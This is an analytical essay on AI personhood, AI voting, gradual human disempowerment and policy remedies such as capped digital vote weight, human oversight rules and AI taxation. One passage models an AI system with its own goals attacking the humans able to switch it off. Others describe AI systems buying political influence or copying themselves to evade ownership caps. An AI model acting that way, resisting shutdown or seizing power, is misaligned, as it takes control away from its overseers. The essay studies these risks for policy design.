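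Waiting has risks too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects the law to eventually recognize some kind of AI personhood, because it develops by analogy and companies already have many of the rights of persons. Sponsors who agree have a reason to act before a suitable case reaches a court.

There is a stronger case for waiting to declare AI non-conscious than for waiting to deny it the vote. If Tennessee denied the vote to minds that deserved it, its legislature could grant it later, though they would have suffered an injustice in the meantime. If it granted the vote too early, human voters might never get a chance to reconsider. But exclusion can last a long time because the people it harms can't vote against it, as with Swiss women, who couldn't vote in federal elections until men approved it in 1971.

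In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Alexander and Caviola (2026) suggest a narrower law that bans only AI voting, or only AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on voting alone would keep companies from manufacturing voters without ruling out other rights. They also mention that taking part in democracy might teach AI systems human norms of civic duty. Nobody has tested this, and testing it first in an election would be dangerous.

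*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers both routes but isn't binding. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Acemoglu also endorsed it, as did David Krueger and Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with others. The declaration doesn't mention voting, but it opposes AI personhood and systems that would deserve it, and it rules out systems that could replicate themselves. Developers who followed it would therefore close the electoral route early.

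The Declaration lets humans choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, provided they have the authority and the capacity to override the AI. Capacity is the harder condition to meet. Carrow's finance ministry kept the authority to reject its software's budget long after it had lost the capacity to write another. The Declaration doesn't explain how a ministry should preserve that capacity or who should pay for it.

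### Who may vote, and how much each vote counts

If Carrow's parliament wanted to give digital minds the vote without risking a permanent human defeat, it could make the law expire after one election. Digital citizens would then need a majority to keep the vote, so humans wouldn't need one to take it away. This would work only if the law expired while humans still had most of the votes.

Parliament could also limit the combined weight of digital votes, for example by fixing it at 10 percent of the total. Human ballots would make up the other 90 percent, so any party with more than 55.6 percent of the human vote (50 ÷ 90) would win however digital citizens voted. In the fourth-year election, each of the 12.8 million digital ballots would count slightly less than a tenth as much as a human ballot.

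This would prevent electoral displacement, but digital citizens could still decide most two-party elections if they voted together. A party that won 52 percent of human votes and no digital ones would have only 46.8 percent of the total and could lose. To be sure of winning without digital votes, a party would need about 56 percent of human votes, and most two-party elections are closer than 56 to 44. The 10 percent would also have to be a maximum, because a guaranteed 10 percent would have given each of Carrow's first 50,000 digital voters the weight of 22 humans.

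Lebanon shows how a fixed share can cause trouble later. For decades it has divided seats in parliament between Christians and Muslims by a set ratio, and it hasn't held an official census since 1932, partly because new figures would reopen the dispute over how to divide the seats. Digital citizens who made up most of the population would have an obvious reason to object to a 10 percent limit.

Giving near-identical copies less voting weight, as in the shared vote that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, would be easier to defend. But officials would need a test of similarity, and anyone manufacturing voters could give each copy just enough separate memories to count as distinct.

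A parliament elected partly by digital voters could repeal any of these rules unless the constitution required a separate majority of humans to consent. Alternatively, digital minds could have a state of their own, where they would vote, and work in Carrow as foreigners. Humans would keep control of Carrow's elections, but the neighbouring state might become much richer and stronger than theirs.

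### Remedies for delegation

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest several policies that might slow it, starting with measurement. Measurement takes few resources, but it has no effect unless someone acts on the results. For example, if a department twice failed to work for a week without its AI systems, Parliament could stop it from buying more. Departments would prepare for the test, and the surest way to prepare would be to keep people who could do the work.

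Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions. The main drawback is the time it takes. Suppose Carrow's tax office issues two million decisions a year and a careful check takes 20 minutes. If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs about 417 reviewers. If they spend 30 seconds on each case, it needs 10 or 11. Either check would satisfy a law that required only a human signature, and the 30-second check would save nearly all the wages spent on careful review.

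Existing oversight rules have this problem. In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies can make bad algorithms look acceptable.

Courts can require more human involvement than a signature on a machine's decision. European Union law gives people some protection against decisions made solely by machines. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having an employee relay the machine's answer.

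Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly "stopgaps", for two reasons. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting around it. And if only some countries adopt limits, the countries with the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. A lasting limit would therefore need international agreement, which would become harder to keep as the gains from breaking it grew.

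This is probably right about investment firms and armies, whose rivals could quickly take advantage of any delay, but it may be too pessimistic about other institutions. Jury trials are slow and expensive, yet several countries have kept them for centuries. A country could insist on human judges and ministers at a small cost relative to its economy. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think that temporary limits could give people time to find something better.

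"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes taxing AI revenue progressively, both to redistribute money and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Suppose a human benefits officer costs 60,000 dollars a year and software that does the same work costs 10,000. A subsidy of 50,000 would make them cost the employer the same. A legislature could repeal the tax at any time, and the AI companies paying it would have plenty of money to lobby for repeal.

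Citizens might also have AI delegates that argue for their interests and keep up with the systems companies and governments use. A tenant's delegate could read a 4,000-page housing bill overnight, find the clause that would let her landlord raise the rent, and write to her representative about it. But she would be relying on AI to protect her from the effects of relying on AI, and if the delegate also cast her vote, it would raise all the problems of an AI proxy. The delegate would be safer if she could easily dismiss it and it came from a different supplier than the government's systems.

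Finally, Kulveit and colleagues want faster, more representative and more robust democratic procedures. But deciding faster can lead to worse decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Robert F. Kennedy's view that his brother's government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Fast decisions can be made easier to reverse. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed a coronavirus law of more than 300 pages in under a week, but the law required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping the temporary powers, and most of them expired after two years. A parliament could approve new government software on similar terms.

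### Remedies that make something else worse

A law against AI votes wouldn't have protected the Carrow that delegated, because no AI system ever voted there. It could even have made things worse if voters believed the law kept humans in charge and stopped worrying about who wrote the budget.

If machines took most jobs, redistributing taxes on AI could keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only shift the burden onto the state. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, and it would gain economic power over them while it was also under pressure to replace its human officials.

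Alaska offers a small example. The state has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised full payments, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would. Voters could punish the politician who cut their dividend, but they couldn't easily get the money back. Most of them also had jobs, which people in a fully automated economy would not have.

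Giving citizens shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on an annual budget vote, though they would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights. Subsidised jobs wouldn't restore much bargaining power either. If benefits officers in subsidised jobs went on strike, the treasury would save money and software could do their work. The subsidy might still be worth paying because it would preserve their skills.

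Kulveit and colleagues find similar trade-offs elsewhere. A state that regulated culture to protect people from AI persuasion would gain power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct control of the state, for example through referendums, would give more influence over it to whoever shaped their opinions.

Some remedies for delegation could make AI votes more likely. Digital minds that owned property and paid tax on their earnings could complain of taxation without representation, as the American colonists did. An off-switch, which the Declaration requires for powerful AI systems, is useful while those systems are tools. If they were voters, whoever held the switch could remove thousands of opponents the night before an election. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to reconcile AI rights with safety by balancing competing rights and guaranteeing due process. For digital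 voters, due process would have to at least prevent the government from shutting them down on its own authority.

### Property without votes

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their proposal is mainly meant to keep humans safe, and it doesn't depend on giving AI the vote.

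They start from the danger that an AI system with goals of its own and the humans who can switch it off will each have a reason to strike first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sides get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if they fight. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so they fight and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

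Now suppose trade would give each side another 2 a year for ten years. Keeping the peace is worth 23, while a surprise attack is still worth only 5. Either side would still attack if it expected the other to, so they also need some trust. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help, because an AI system that can enforce its contracts has a reason to expect trade to continue.

The argument depends on humans having something to sell. If trade with humans were worth only 0.1 a year to the AI system, peace would be worth 4 to it and attacking would again be worth more. Comparative advantage might preserve some trade even if AI did everything better, as Duvenaud accepts in principle. But economic rights would protect humans least in a country where machines had already made human work nearly worthless.

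Legislatures could grant such rights without deciding whether AI is conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that companies, trusts and states can all act in law without being conscious. Alexander and Caviola, like Milei, argue that the law could influence AI systems by taking their assets, but they stress that nobody knows whether this would work on a real system.

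Wealth could still buy political influence. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, companies in the United States have been able to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising, as long as they do it independently of candidates. A rich AI system could do the same through a company, or could buy newspapers and hire lobbyists. Even if only humans could vote, they might hear mostly arguments that AI systems paid for.

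The law could let AI systems own property but forbid them to spend money on elections, as the United States already does with foreign visitors. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against an AI system that acted through human friends, and it wouldn't cover the influence an AI system had as a large employer or landlord. Most AI workers might never have much to spend, because competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. The danger would come from the few that owned chips, patents or companies.

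Salib and Goldstein's proposal also conflicts with one of Kulveit and colleagues' remedies, restricting AI ownership of assets. AI systems with no property would have less to lose by fighting, while those with a lot could gain control of the economy peacefully. Capping how much each system could own might reduce both dangers, though a system could avoid the cap by copying itself.

### Taking back the vote and taking back the work

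Suppose Carrow holds a referendum on withdrawing the vote from digital citizens. Everyone takes part and every digital citizen votes against. The share of humans who would have to support repeal rises quickly:

| Digital share of the vote | Humans needed for a simple majority | Humans needed for a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 70% |
| 10% | 56% | 74% |
| 25% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 83% | Impossible |
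| 50% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the number of digital voters doubled every six months, their share of the electorate would grow from 10 to 50 percent in about nineteen months. Putting their right to vote in the constitution would make it harder to grant but also harder to repeal, so a country that wanted to be able to reverse the decision might prefer an ordinary law with an expiry date.

Governments have taken the vote away from large groups before. New Jersey let some women vote after 1776 and stopped in 1807. Many American states once allowed immigrants to vote before they became citizens, and Arkansas was the last to end this, in 1926. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, after the state adopted rules to exclude them. In all three cases, the people who lost the vote were a minority of the electorate. Most people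 now regard at least the exclusion of women and Black voters as a serious injustice, so a parliament that believed digital citizens were persons would be reluctant to follow these examples.

People can take work back from AI without taking away anyone's rights, but they may no longer have the skills to do it. Those skills can start to decline before AI can do the work well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect a machine to replace it.

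People can also lose skills while still doing the job. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun to use AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods and wasn't a controlled experiment, so something else may have contributed.

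Lost skills can be relearned. American nuclear laboratories stopped making a secret warhead material called Fogbank around 1989. When they needed it again about a decade later, they had few records of the process, and nearly all the people who knew it had left. They managed to make it again after years of work and tens of millions of dollars. They could take that long because the existing warheads still worked, whereas a country that couldn't collect taxes without its software would have less time.

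Suppose Carrow wants 200 budget economists, training one takes five years, and each expert can train four people at a time. If 10 experts remain, there will be 50 after five years and 250 after ten. If only 2 remain, reaching 250 takes fifteen years. An AI tutor could speed this up, but the new economists might then learn to judge budgets by the standards of the system they were supposed to replace. A government that started with two experts would also have to win three or four elections in a row while defending budgets worse than the software's.
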